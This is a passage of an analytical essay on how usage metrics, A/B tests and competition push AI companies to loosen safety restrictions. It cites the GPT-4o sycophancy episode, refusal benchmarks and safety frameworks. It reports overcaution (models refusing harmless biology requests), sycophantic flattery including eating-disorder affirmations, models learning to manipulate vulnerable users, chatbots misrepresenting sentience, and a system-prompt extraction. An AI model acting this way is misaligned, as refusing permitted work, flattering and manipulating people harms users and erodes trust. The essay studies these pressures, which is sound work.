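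For GPT-4, the negative effect of a refusal shrank from 17.4 points in the March 2023 version to 9.8 points in the January 2024 version. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the newer models in the data, showed almost no such effect. These numbers may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude today, because many of the users were enthusiasts or testers, and someone who leaves a conversation may still keep using the product.

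Raw usage figures can also lead a company to overestimate how much its restrictions discourage use. Users of the model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but Kireyev attributes only about 3 of those points to the refusal, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early anyway.

In the earlier example of a company with 1,000,000 requests, replacing the broad filter with the narrow one let through 18,000 more harmless requests and 15 more harmful ones. If each block lowers the chance that the user sends another message by 10 percentage points, about 1,800 more conversations continue after the change. One or two of these follow a harmful answer, and these also raise the usage figures.

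Companies have a reason not to test a looser filter this directly. As Kireyev points out, they would have to answer risky requests on purpose to see how users respond. Usage figures therefore probably affect restrictions more often through updates that change many things at once, including the number of refusals.

Most companies check safety before the A/B test, but a pass mark gives a restriction limited protection, because the A/B test can still favour the less safe of two models that pass. Suppose a model passes if it gives harmful answers to no more than 2% of test prompts, and one candidate gives them to 0.5% and another to 1.9%. Both pass. If users return more often to the second, the company releases it and gives up most of its safety margin without anyone having decided to.

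*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta updated its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each new version had to pass automated safety tests and a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave, and then competed on engagement in a seven-day A/B test. Over 15 versions, false refusals on real users' requests fell from more than 20% to under 5%. This may well have been a pure improvement. But the measures the paper lists as most significant, which include false refusals, preachiness and willingness to cooperate, do not include a rate of harmful answers. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the model also became less safe as it became more permissive.

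### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a company trusting such figures too much. OpenAI has given its own account, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI started measuring how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalled that this was controversial because researchers didn't see why it would matter. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

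The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Similarly, at Meta, giving weight to hearts reduced safety's share of the total weight.

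The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* (2025) reported that OpenAI had relied heavily on users' preferences when it trained GPT-4o, using comparisons between two answers that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Engineers kept using these comparisons for later updates because GPT-4o was so popular, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

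For the April update, the engineers built many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the answers of a candidate the engineers called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried out each candidate by hand. Its members said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged flattery during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the flattery.

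OpenAI did not require a test for flattery before releasing a model, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The team therefore had only its impressions to weigh against good scores on everything the company measured. Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that acting on a hunch feels risky to researchers because they build their careers on improving measurable scores. OpenAI released HH to all users on 24 and 25 April because of what it called "positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

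Users complained immediately. One had jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". Other answers were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness for a user who posed as a person with an eating disorder and asked for them.

OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already said that the assistant should not flatter users or always agree with them. After the update, GPT-4o broke these rules more often, so OpenAI had loosened a restriction without intending to.

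OpenAI gave up on the update on Sunday, 27 April, and began withdrawing it the next day. In the meantime it wrote a new system prompt, which may have removed part of the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the old prompt, which included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". In its account of 2 May, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised, among other changes, that behaviour problems could block future launches.

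The withdrawal corrected only part of the problem. OpenAI reversed the update that users had noticed, HH, and went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### When test users and vocal users disagree

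Two of the five forces, usage figures and vocal users, pushed in opposite directions in April 2025. Users in the A/B test liked HH, but the most vocal users hated it. OpenAI followed the usage figures when it launched HH, then tightened a restriction three days later in response to the vocal users. In August, many vocal users wanted GPT-4o back because of its warmth. The second premise therefore needs to be qualified, because heavy users complain loudly about whatever bothers them, including, at times, a model with too few limits.

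In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy one compliment but be tired of them by the fiftieth. This could explain why the same behaviour did well in a test and badly in public, although the people who posted about it were not a random sample of users.

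The speed of the correction depended on the kind of fault. Users could see the flattery in their own conversations and post screenshots. If HH had instead become slightly more willing to help with dangerous biology, the users in the A/B test would have had no reason to dislike it, and the vocal users would have had little to post.

Lambert attributes the model's flattery to a simple error of training and evaluation. He rejects the view, common among people he knows in AI, that OpenAI made it flattering on purpose to keep users hooked. The people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies told him they had more immediate problems than retention, chiefly making models "correctly permissive across a range of sensitive topics". The Times report shows that return rates influenced the decision to launch, but not that anyone wanted flattery. The third premise doesn't require anyone to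 want it, because if flattering candidates do better in A/B tests and the company releases the winners, its models will become more flattering anyway. The trainers' comments to Lambert also suggest that some pressure to refuse less comes from their idea of a good model, independently of usage figures.

### Why an A/B test misses rare harm

An A/B test detects a difference only if the groups are large enough. Companies commonly accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). If the share of users who do something is p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, the number of users needed in each group is approximately

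n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 follows from the two chosen probabilities. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the groups, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many users.

| Change to detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Daily return rises from 50% to 50.5% | 157,000 |
| A harm doubles from 1 to 2 users in 100,000 | 2.4 million |

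In a test with 157,000 users per group, a company could expect to detect the small rise in daily return. The same test would average 1.6 cases of the harm in one group and 3.1 in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The company would see that the new version was more popular but find no evidence that it was more dangerous.

Meta's test of the heart emoji was larger, with a million prompts for each version. It easily detected the 28% rise in hearts and barely detected a rise of 9.7%. If a harm followed one prompt in 100,000 with the old version and twice as many with the new one, a test of this size would be expected to produce 10 and 20 cases, a difference slightly short of significance at the 5% level.

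The arithmetic also limits the third premise. Suppose the narrow filter in the earlier example raises the share of continued conversations from 50% to 50.18%, a gain of 1,800 per million. An A/B test would need about 1.2 million conversations in each group to detect this gain. Many changes to a single filter would therefore not show clearly in the figures, whether they raised or lowered them. A test is more likely to detect a gain from a general decline in refusals, or from a change of tone that affects every conversation.

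The largest companies have enough users to run such a test. Two groups of 2.4 million are less than 1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. The test would be worth running, because if all 500 million received the more dangerous version, a doubling of the rate of harm from 1 to 2 in 100,000 would mean 5,000 more people harmed. But the test would also expose 2.4 million people to the version suspected of being more dangerous.

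No test can detect a harm that the company doesn't record. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If a version of GPT-4o had made conversations involving self-harm or distress ten times as common, OpenAI's figures would not have shown the increase unless it also changed how users rated the model or how often they came back.

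OpenAI later checked a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. It can now use this measure to compare versions of ChatGPT. A rise of a tenth, from 0.07% to 0.077%, would add 56,000 people, and detecting it in a randomised test would again take about 2.4 million users in each group. If such a test found more signs of distress with one version than with the other, that would be good evidence that the version made a difference, even though signs of distress in a conversation do not prove that ChatGPT caused it.

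Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users, of whom as few as 2% were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate the vulnerable users while behaving properly with everyone else. Real users may be harder to tell apart, but if a deployed model did the same, the manipulated users would raise its ratings and the others would have no manipulation to report.

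Some harmful behaviour may improve a model's usage figures. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations between chatbots and people, many of whom had exchanged thousands of messages with them. After a message that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It was more than 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may invite such messages. Still, a company that treats longer conversations as a success would rate these conversations among its most successful.

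### Whether long-run retention rewards restraint

A company might avoid much of this by measuring satisfaction over months instead of days. Users who tire of flattery or regret bad advice eventually leave, so a more restrained model could score better on long-run retention. After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

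There is some evidence that users turn away from excesses such as flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found in online discussions that some people who noticed flattery stopped conversing with the model and used it only for practical tasks, though the discussions don't show how common this is. At Meta, a reward model trained on paid raters' choices between answers in users' conversations scored the twelfth version of the AI characters above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual range. That version used far more emojis, and when real users got it, usage fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on predicted approval, and afterwards they limited how far a new version could outscore its predecessor on this measure. Usage figures can therefore correct misleading ratings, in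 this case within a week. But here they corrected a fault that users disliked, so the case is no evidence that users would favour a model that refuses requests.

Other evidence suggests that the models that do well on short-run figures also do well on long-run ones. Han and colleagues compared new users' ratings on their first day with whether they were still active in their second week. The odds of staying were 8% higher when the share of answers given a heart was 10 percentage points higher, and 7% lower when the share given a thumbs-down was 10 points higher. This may simply be because contented people are more likely both to give hearts and to stay. But if refusals reduce satisfaction, they could lower retention as well. GPT-5 was less flattering than GPT-4o and, according to outside experts, safer. Two months after its release, Turley told OpenAI's staff in a "Code Orange" memo that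 the model wasn't connecting with users.

Long-run satisfaction is also hard to measure in time to act on it. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) notes that inferring long-term outcomes from short experiments is difficult even when the subjects are human. Longer tests are the alternative, but OpenAI released major updates to GPT-4o roughly every ten weeks, so two more would have come out before a six-month test of one version ended.

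Even a perfect measure of long-run satisfaction would cover only the people who use the product. That is enough to test a restriction on flattery, and perhaps some restrictions on health advice, because the person harmed by a lax rule is the user, who may come to resent it. But it would miss the harm from loosening a restriction that protects other people. A fraudster who gets a convincing letter to send to pensioners has good reason to use the product again, and his victims don't appear in the retention figures.

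## Rival products and the threat of users leaving

A company's figures don't show where users go when they stop returning. They may have tired of chatbots or switched to a rival that refuses less. According to the fourth premise, the fear of losing users to such a rival pushes companies to loosen restrictions.

### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a product gets worse, customers can stop buying it, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. When customers leave, the company loses money but isn't told why. Customers who complain explain what is wrong, but the company can more easily ignore them if they have nowhere else to go. Hirschman added that loyal customers put off leaving and complain in the meantime. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o's return behaved like this, since they could have moved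 to another company's chatbot.

Users leave without explaining why, so a company can easily misread their reasons. In May 2026 Google changed the usage limits on its Gemini chatbot, and subscribers complained that they were hitting them much sooner. Android Authority's *Gemini's new limits are already frustrating users* (2026) reports that several cancelled. Those cancellations had nothing to do with what Gemini refuses, but a count of lost subscribers would not distinguish them from cancellations over refusals.

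Hirschman also saw that competition may put little pressure on companies if they merely swap dissatisfied customers. A user on Google's developer forum seems to have been part of such a swap. In the post *Full responses now get erased instead of stopping generation*, they describe discovering Gemini after GPT "started declining" and enjoying the freedom it gave. A later update added filters that, in the user's view, blocked normal creative work. If as many people leave Gemini for ChatGPT as leave ChatGPT for Gemini, neither company loses users overall. Departures favour loosening only if the looser company gains users at the stricter one's expense.

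Users leaving can also reduce the number of complaints. Hirschman argued that the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have been the most forceful critics. If a strict company's novelists all move to a rival, the company loses revenue but also faces less pressure from vocal users.

### What it costs to switch

Someone who only asks questions can switch chatbots easily, because the same question works in any of them. Many people also use more than one, so if one chatbot refuses a request, they can paste it into another and keep both accounts. The first company then loses only that request, which is a smaller loss than a cancellation, though the user may gradually shift more work to the rival.

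Software developers can often switch almost as easily. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, sent identical biology prompts to 19 models from 13 companies, reaching many of them through OpenRouter, a service that offers different companies' models through one interface. A developer using such a service can try a rival model by changing the model's name in the code. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, and a user who runs a downloaded copy can keep it unchanged, whatever restrictions its maker adds later.

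Other users would lose a lot by moving. Someone who has shared months of personal details with a chatbot can't easily transfer them to a competitor's, and someone attached to a particular model may not accept a substitute. A business may have a contract, a completed security review and software tuned to one model. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* reports on Jack Darcy, an Australian developer working on a platform for trauma victims. When Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the settings that let developers adjust its safety filters appeared to stop working, and apps covering subjects such as sexual violence broke. A developer in this position can change models, but has to retest the whole application with people's welfare at stake.

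Suppose a user meets 20 wrongful refusals a month, each wasting 50 cents' worth of time, and a rival chatbot would answer all of those requests. Switching would save the user $10 worth of time a month. If replacing the stored memory and old habits takes $60 worth of effort, the user breaks even after six months. A user who already has both chatbots can send the 20 requests to the rival immediately.

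Refusals matter much more to customers who use a model to run a process with many steps than to casual users. Weidener and colleagues point out that in automated protein design, a refusal at any step stops the process. If a model wrongly refuses 5% of steps and the refusals are independent, a ten-step process fails about 40% of the time. These customers therefore have a strong reason to leave over a refusal rate that casual users would barely notice.

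### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies sell similar chatbots, and each chooses between strict and loose restrictions. If both are strict, each earns 5. If only one loosens, it wins the other's dissatisfied users and earns 7, while the strict company earns 2. If both loosen, neither wins users from the other, but both pay for more scandals and lawsuits, so each earns 3. The table shows what one company earns, depending on what its rival does. The last two rows subtract an amount for business customers who leave a company when it loosens.

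| The company's choice | Rival is strict | Rival is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 2 |
| Loose, no charge | 7 | 3 |
| Loose, charge of 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Loose, charge of 3 | 4 | 0 |

With no charge, a company earns more by loosening whatever its rival does. It earns 7 instead of 5 if the rival stays strict, and 3 instead of 2 if the rival loosens. Both companies therefore loosen and earn 3 each, although both would have earned 5 if they had stayed strict. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the managers in it may loosen restrictions even if they would all prefer to keep them strict.

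With a charge of 3, each company does better by being strict whatever its rival does, because 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 0. Both companies therefore stay strict, and competition does not loosen their restrictions.

If the charge is between 1 and 2, competition makes the two companies' products differ, with one strict and the other loose. At 1.5, for example, a company does better to loosen if its rival is strict (5.5 against 5), but to stay strict if its rival is loose (2 against 1.5). Products can also differ if the charge varies between companies. A company that sells mainly to cautious businesses may face a charge of 3 and stay strict, while a rival that sells to individuals faces none and loosens.

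Companion and role-play apps are probably closest to the game without a charge, because their customers are individuals who may want what a restriction rules out. Customer-service software for banks or schools should be closer to the game with a charge of 3, since the buyer would be held responsible for an offensive or dangerous reply. But some businesses want looser models, and a biotechnology firm or a developer like Darcy might leave a strict company. Replika, an app for creating AI friends, ran on OpenAI's technology until the two companies stopped working together. Its users often had sexual conversations with these friends, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

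The game also assumes that the companies choose only once. Suppose instead that they choose every year, and that each would loosen if its rival did. A company that loosens then gains 2 in the first year (7 instead of 5) and loses 2 in every later year (3 instead of 5), so it is worse off overall from the third year on. Two companies that expect to compete for a long time could therefore both stay strict without an agreement or a common rule. However, each would have to notice when the other loosens, which is difficult because companies change restrictions without announcing it.

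The dilemma also depends on both companies earning less when both are loose than when both are strict. If their restrictions mostly block harmless requests, loosening them might attract new customers and cause few scandals, and each company might earn 6 when both loosen. Competition would then speed up a change that benefits both companies and perhaps the public.

### Code Orange and code red

In October 2025, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" in an announcement to all OpenAI employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, quote him as writing that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". The announcement linked to a list of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That same month, Altman promised to relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions, including the ban on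 erotica.

Turley also said in the Code Orange announcement that GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, had worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare the model with GPT-4o. The director of the Stanford lab said that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition, but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI was therefore worried about the popularity of a model that served vulnerable users better than its predecessor.

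OpenAI was not losing users overall, since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by the autumn, 100 million more than in August. The fourth premise does not require users to have left already, because a company can react to the possibility that they will. But the evidence for a link between rivals and restrictions is circumstantial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that Turley asked anyone to weaken a safeguard, and users who found GPT-5 cold may have wanted a warmer tone, which a company can provide without answering more dangerous requests.

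In early December Altman went further and declared a "code red". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*, which summarises his memo from a Wall Street Journal report, he told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. Google had released Gemini 3, a widely praised model, two weeks earlier. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders had declared code reds before, whenever they wanted everyone to work on a single goal.

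The code red was mostly about making ChatGPT more capable. Altman promised faster and more reliable answers, more personalisation, and a chatbot able to answer a wider range of questions, which could mean fewer refusals, more knowledge or both. He also claimed that OpenAI's next reasoning model would beat Gemini 3. Strong competition over ability may relieve some of the pressure to loosen restrictions, because a company that can win users back with a better model has less need to loosen them.

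### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Two companies have safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI promises not to release a model with these abilities until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area.

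Before lowering its safeguards in response to another developer, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what that developer has done, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, which it says is meant to avoid a "race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause allowing such changes drew criticism when OpenAI published the framework.

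Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's scored 80. If a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at 30, OpenAI could go down to 31, provided it met the other conditions. A second rival at 10 could lower the limit to 11. OpenAI's minimum therefore depends on the least careful developer with a sufficiently dangerous model. If two companies both started at 80 and followed this clause, they could not push each other lower, because neither could lower its safeguards first.

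The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as more rivals release such models. Removing a filter from ChatGPT adds less risk if anyone planning an attack can already get help elsewhere. OpenAI also considers rivals' releases when it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient in the first place. It sets no separate conditions for that judgement, though it promises in general to publish its reasons for releasing a model.

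According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces this commitment with promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this has not yet happened.

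Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise applies if a competitor is level with Anthropic and has weak safeguards, which is when the temptation to hurry is greatest.

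The promises in the Anthropic policy that depend on rivals mainly concern delays, so the policy supports the fourth premise less than it first appears to. Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers, whatever other companies do. Competition can also tighten its safeguards, because Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival that introduces a significantly better protection, if Anthropic could adopt it for the same cost or less.

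In its July 2026 version, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations too. That version also requires Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any decision to go ahead that is based largely on the risk other companies already pose.

Both policies show that companies take rivals into account even when deciding how to prevent catastrophes. The policies barely cover ordinary restrictions, such as those on sexual content or flattery, which OpenAI and Anthropic can loosen without meeting any of these conditions.

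### Whether competition makes models alike

If competition always worked as in the game without a charge, companies' models should become equally permissive. Weidener and colleagues' May 2026 test is a good place to look for this, because biologists know how to use other models and have strong reasons to leave one that refuses.

They wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. One version concerned a harmless human protein, another a protein from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and a third a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled microbes. The wording otherwise stayed nearly the same. They gave each model each of the 141 prompts five times, and three other models judged whether the response was a refusal. The tested models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

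| Model | Refusals, harmless human proteins | Refusals, toxins and most controlled microbes | Refusals, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
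| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Even the prompts about toxins describe legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin, so refusing them is not necessarily correct. Weidener and colleagues therefore also tried 15 prompts that clearly asked for help causing harm. All the Claude models, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 refused every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of the time. Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts.

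The main models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI thus agreed on the clearly harmful requests but disagreed widely on the rest, because their safety margins differed. The fourth premise should apply most strongly to the safety margin, since the people it blocks are mostly legitimate customers. Yet the four companies had margins of very different sizes even though they were competing for many of the same customers.

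Anthropic's new model was also stricter than its previous one. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of the prompts about harmless proteins as Opus 4.6. It usually refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 usually answered, and usually answered none that Opus 4.6 usually refused. It refused no more of the prompts about toxins, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models cited the company's safety policy, which suggests that a filter, rather than the model's own judgement, produced many of them.

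The test has limits as evidence about competition. Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and they tested models through developers' interfaces rather than consumer apps. They also ran all the tests in May 2026, but testing for convergence would require comparing the spread between companies at two dates. The spread may have been smaller in May 2026 than a year earlier. Eleven of the 19 models refused fewer than 10% of the prompts, so a supporter of the premise could argue that most of the market had already become permissive and the strict companies had yet to follow.

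Anthropic later narrowed its biology filters, as the premise predicts. But it knew when it launched Fable 5 that the model's filter was too broad, so it would have had reason to narrow it even without rivals.

A company with strict restrictions can also keep its customers for reasons unrelated to those restrictions. Someone who writes software all day and asks about proteins once a month will choose the model that is best at programming and ask a different one about proteins. The revenue lost because of a strict biology filter may then be too small to notice, even if nearly every biologist has left.

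## Why prevented harms are hard to see

A company whose strict filter drives biologists away can look for them among its cancelled accounts, but it cannot identify the people the filter protected, because nothing happened to them. According to the fifth premise, this puts defenders of a restriction at a disadvantage, because critics can show examples of refusals but nobody can show the harms those refusals prevented.

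The company's logs record each blocked request, and reviewers can judge that some of those requests were harmful. But the logs don't show what the person would have done with an answer. Someone who asks how to poison a neighbour may be angry and never act, or may find the method elsewhere. The harm a refusal prevents is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the model had answered, and nobody can observe the latter.

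A prevented harm leaves no victim to report it, whereas a person who is refused usually knows about the refusal. The exception is a hidden restriction, such as Fable 5's original limit on AI research, which the people it affects can't see.

### Voters and natural disasters

Prevention has the same problem in politics, where the records are better. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether American voters reward a president's party for preparing for disasters or only for paying for relief afterwards. They combined data on election results, federal spending and disaster damage from nearly all 3,141 US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness included flood barriers and contingency plans. They adjusted for national swings and compared each county with itself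 at other elections, so lasting differences between counties could not explain the results.

Disaster relief won votes, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, and each additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. A 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage in the next election cycle, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra put the saving at about $15 per dollar when later years are included. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

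The fifth premise predicts this pattern, but invisibility may not be the cause. Healy and Malhotra suggested that voters ignore preparedness because they can't observe how bad a disaster would have been without it, but they did not test this directly. They did find that larger projects, which are easier to notice, won no more votes than smaller ones. Relief won votes only when the money went directly to individuals. Voters gave no credit for collective relief such as clearing debris, even though a cleared street is easy to see. People may reward what they receive personally. If so, pressure would still favour loosening, because an AI user receives an answer personally but shares the protection of a filter with everyone else. That pressure would come from the difference between concentrated and diffuse interests, which is the subject of the first premise, and the fifth would add little.

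Voters may also care more about prevention than election results suggest. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports large national surveys in which most Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. People answering a survey don't have to pay for the prevention they favour, but ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may not hear about prevention, whereas relief follows an event already in the news. If the same is true of AI, knowing what restrictions prevent would lead more people to defend them.

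People would also have to believe reports that harm was prevented. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which politicians know their own motives and voters don't. In this model, fully rational voters re-elect politicians at very high rates even though they are certain the politicians spend too little on prevention. An AI company that announces how many attacks its filter stopped is similarly hard to trust, because it decides what counts as an attack and benefits from looking careful.

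A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In late 2006, about a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of the city's residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The difference between the two questions exaggerates the fall, but Healy and Malhotra concluded that even Katrina had probably raised interest in preparedness only temporarily.

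### What two quiet years prove

Since nobody can point to a prevented harm, both critics and defenders of a restriction may argue from the absence of incidents. After two years without any, critics may conclude that the restriction is unnecessary, while defenders may conclude that it works.

Suppose that a serious incident has the same chance p of happening each month, independent of earlier months. The chance of 24 months without one is (1 − p)²⁴. If none happens in that time, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, only values of p for which (1 − p)²⁴ is below 0.05. Solving (1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), so two years without a serious incident are still compatible with a monthly chance of about 11.7%.

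| Monthly chance of an incident | Chance of 24 quiet months | Chance of an incident in the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 11% |
| 3% | 48% | 31% |
| 6% | 23% | 52% |
| 11.7% | 5% | 78% |

Doctors use a quick version of this calculation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a complication they have never seen may still occur. If it has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit of its probability at 95% confidence is about 3/n, if n is more than 30. By this rule, lowering the limit to 1% a month would take about 300 months, or 25 years, without an incident.

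The 12% figure is an upper limit, so a company that treated it as an estimate would exaggerate the danger. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Supposedly neutral estimates also disagree. Treating every monthly chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start gives an estimate of 3.8% after 24 quiet months, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, gives 2%. The article recommends using all the available information and argues that it is better to "be candid than conservative". For an AI company, that information would include how often people try to misuse the model and how often testers get past the filter.

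The filter was also working throughout those 24 months, so the record is evidence only about the risk with the filter in place. A longer quiet period would have the same limitation. Suppose the monthly chance of an incident is 1% with the filter, and the company wonders whether it would be 1% or 6% without it. Because the filter was on, the chance of two quiet years was 79% in either case, so the quiet record gives the company no information about whether it needs the filter.

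The company could find out by removing the filter, but the early evidence would probably mislead it. Even if the monthly chance of an incident rose to 6%, the first six months would have a 69% chance of passing without one. If they did, managers who had expected no harm would seem to have been right.

### Drug approval and the opposite asymmetry

Critics of drug regulation have argued that invisible victims make its rules too strict. When a regulator approves a dangerous drug, doctors and journalists can identify the people it injures. When a regulator delays a good drug, some patients die of their disease, and their families may never learn that a treatment existed. A regulator who fears blame will therefore worry more about approving a bad drug than about delaying a good one. If the same applies to AI, the fifth premise is wrong about which mistake has the more visible victims.

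The best-known example is thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept it off the American market under the existing law, although some doctors had received it for experimental use. In 1962 Congress nevertheless passed a stricter law, which required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also removed the deadline for the FDA's decisions.

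Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure what the 1962 US drug law cost consumers. New chemical entities (drugs with a chemical formula nobody had sold before) fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted a statistical model to the years up to 1962, using prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the law. He concluded that consumers lost far more by missing effective drugs than they saved by not buying ineffective ones, and he estimated the net loss as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

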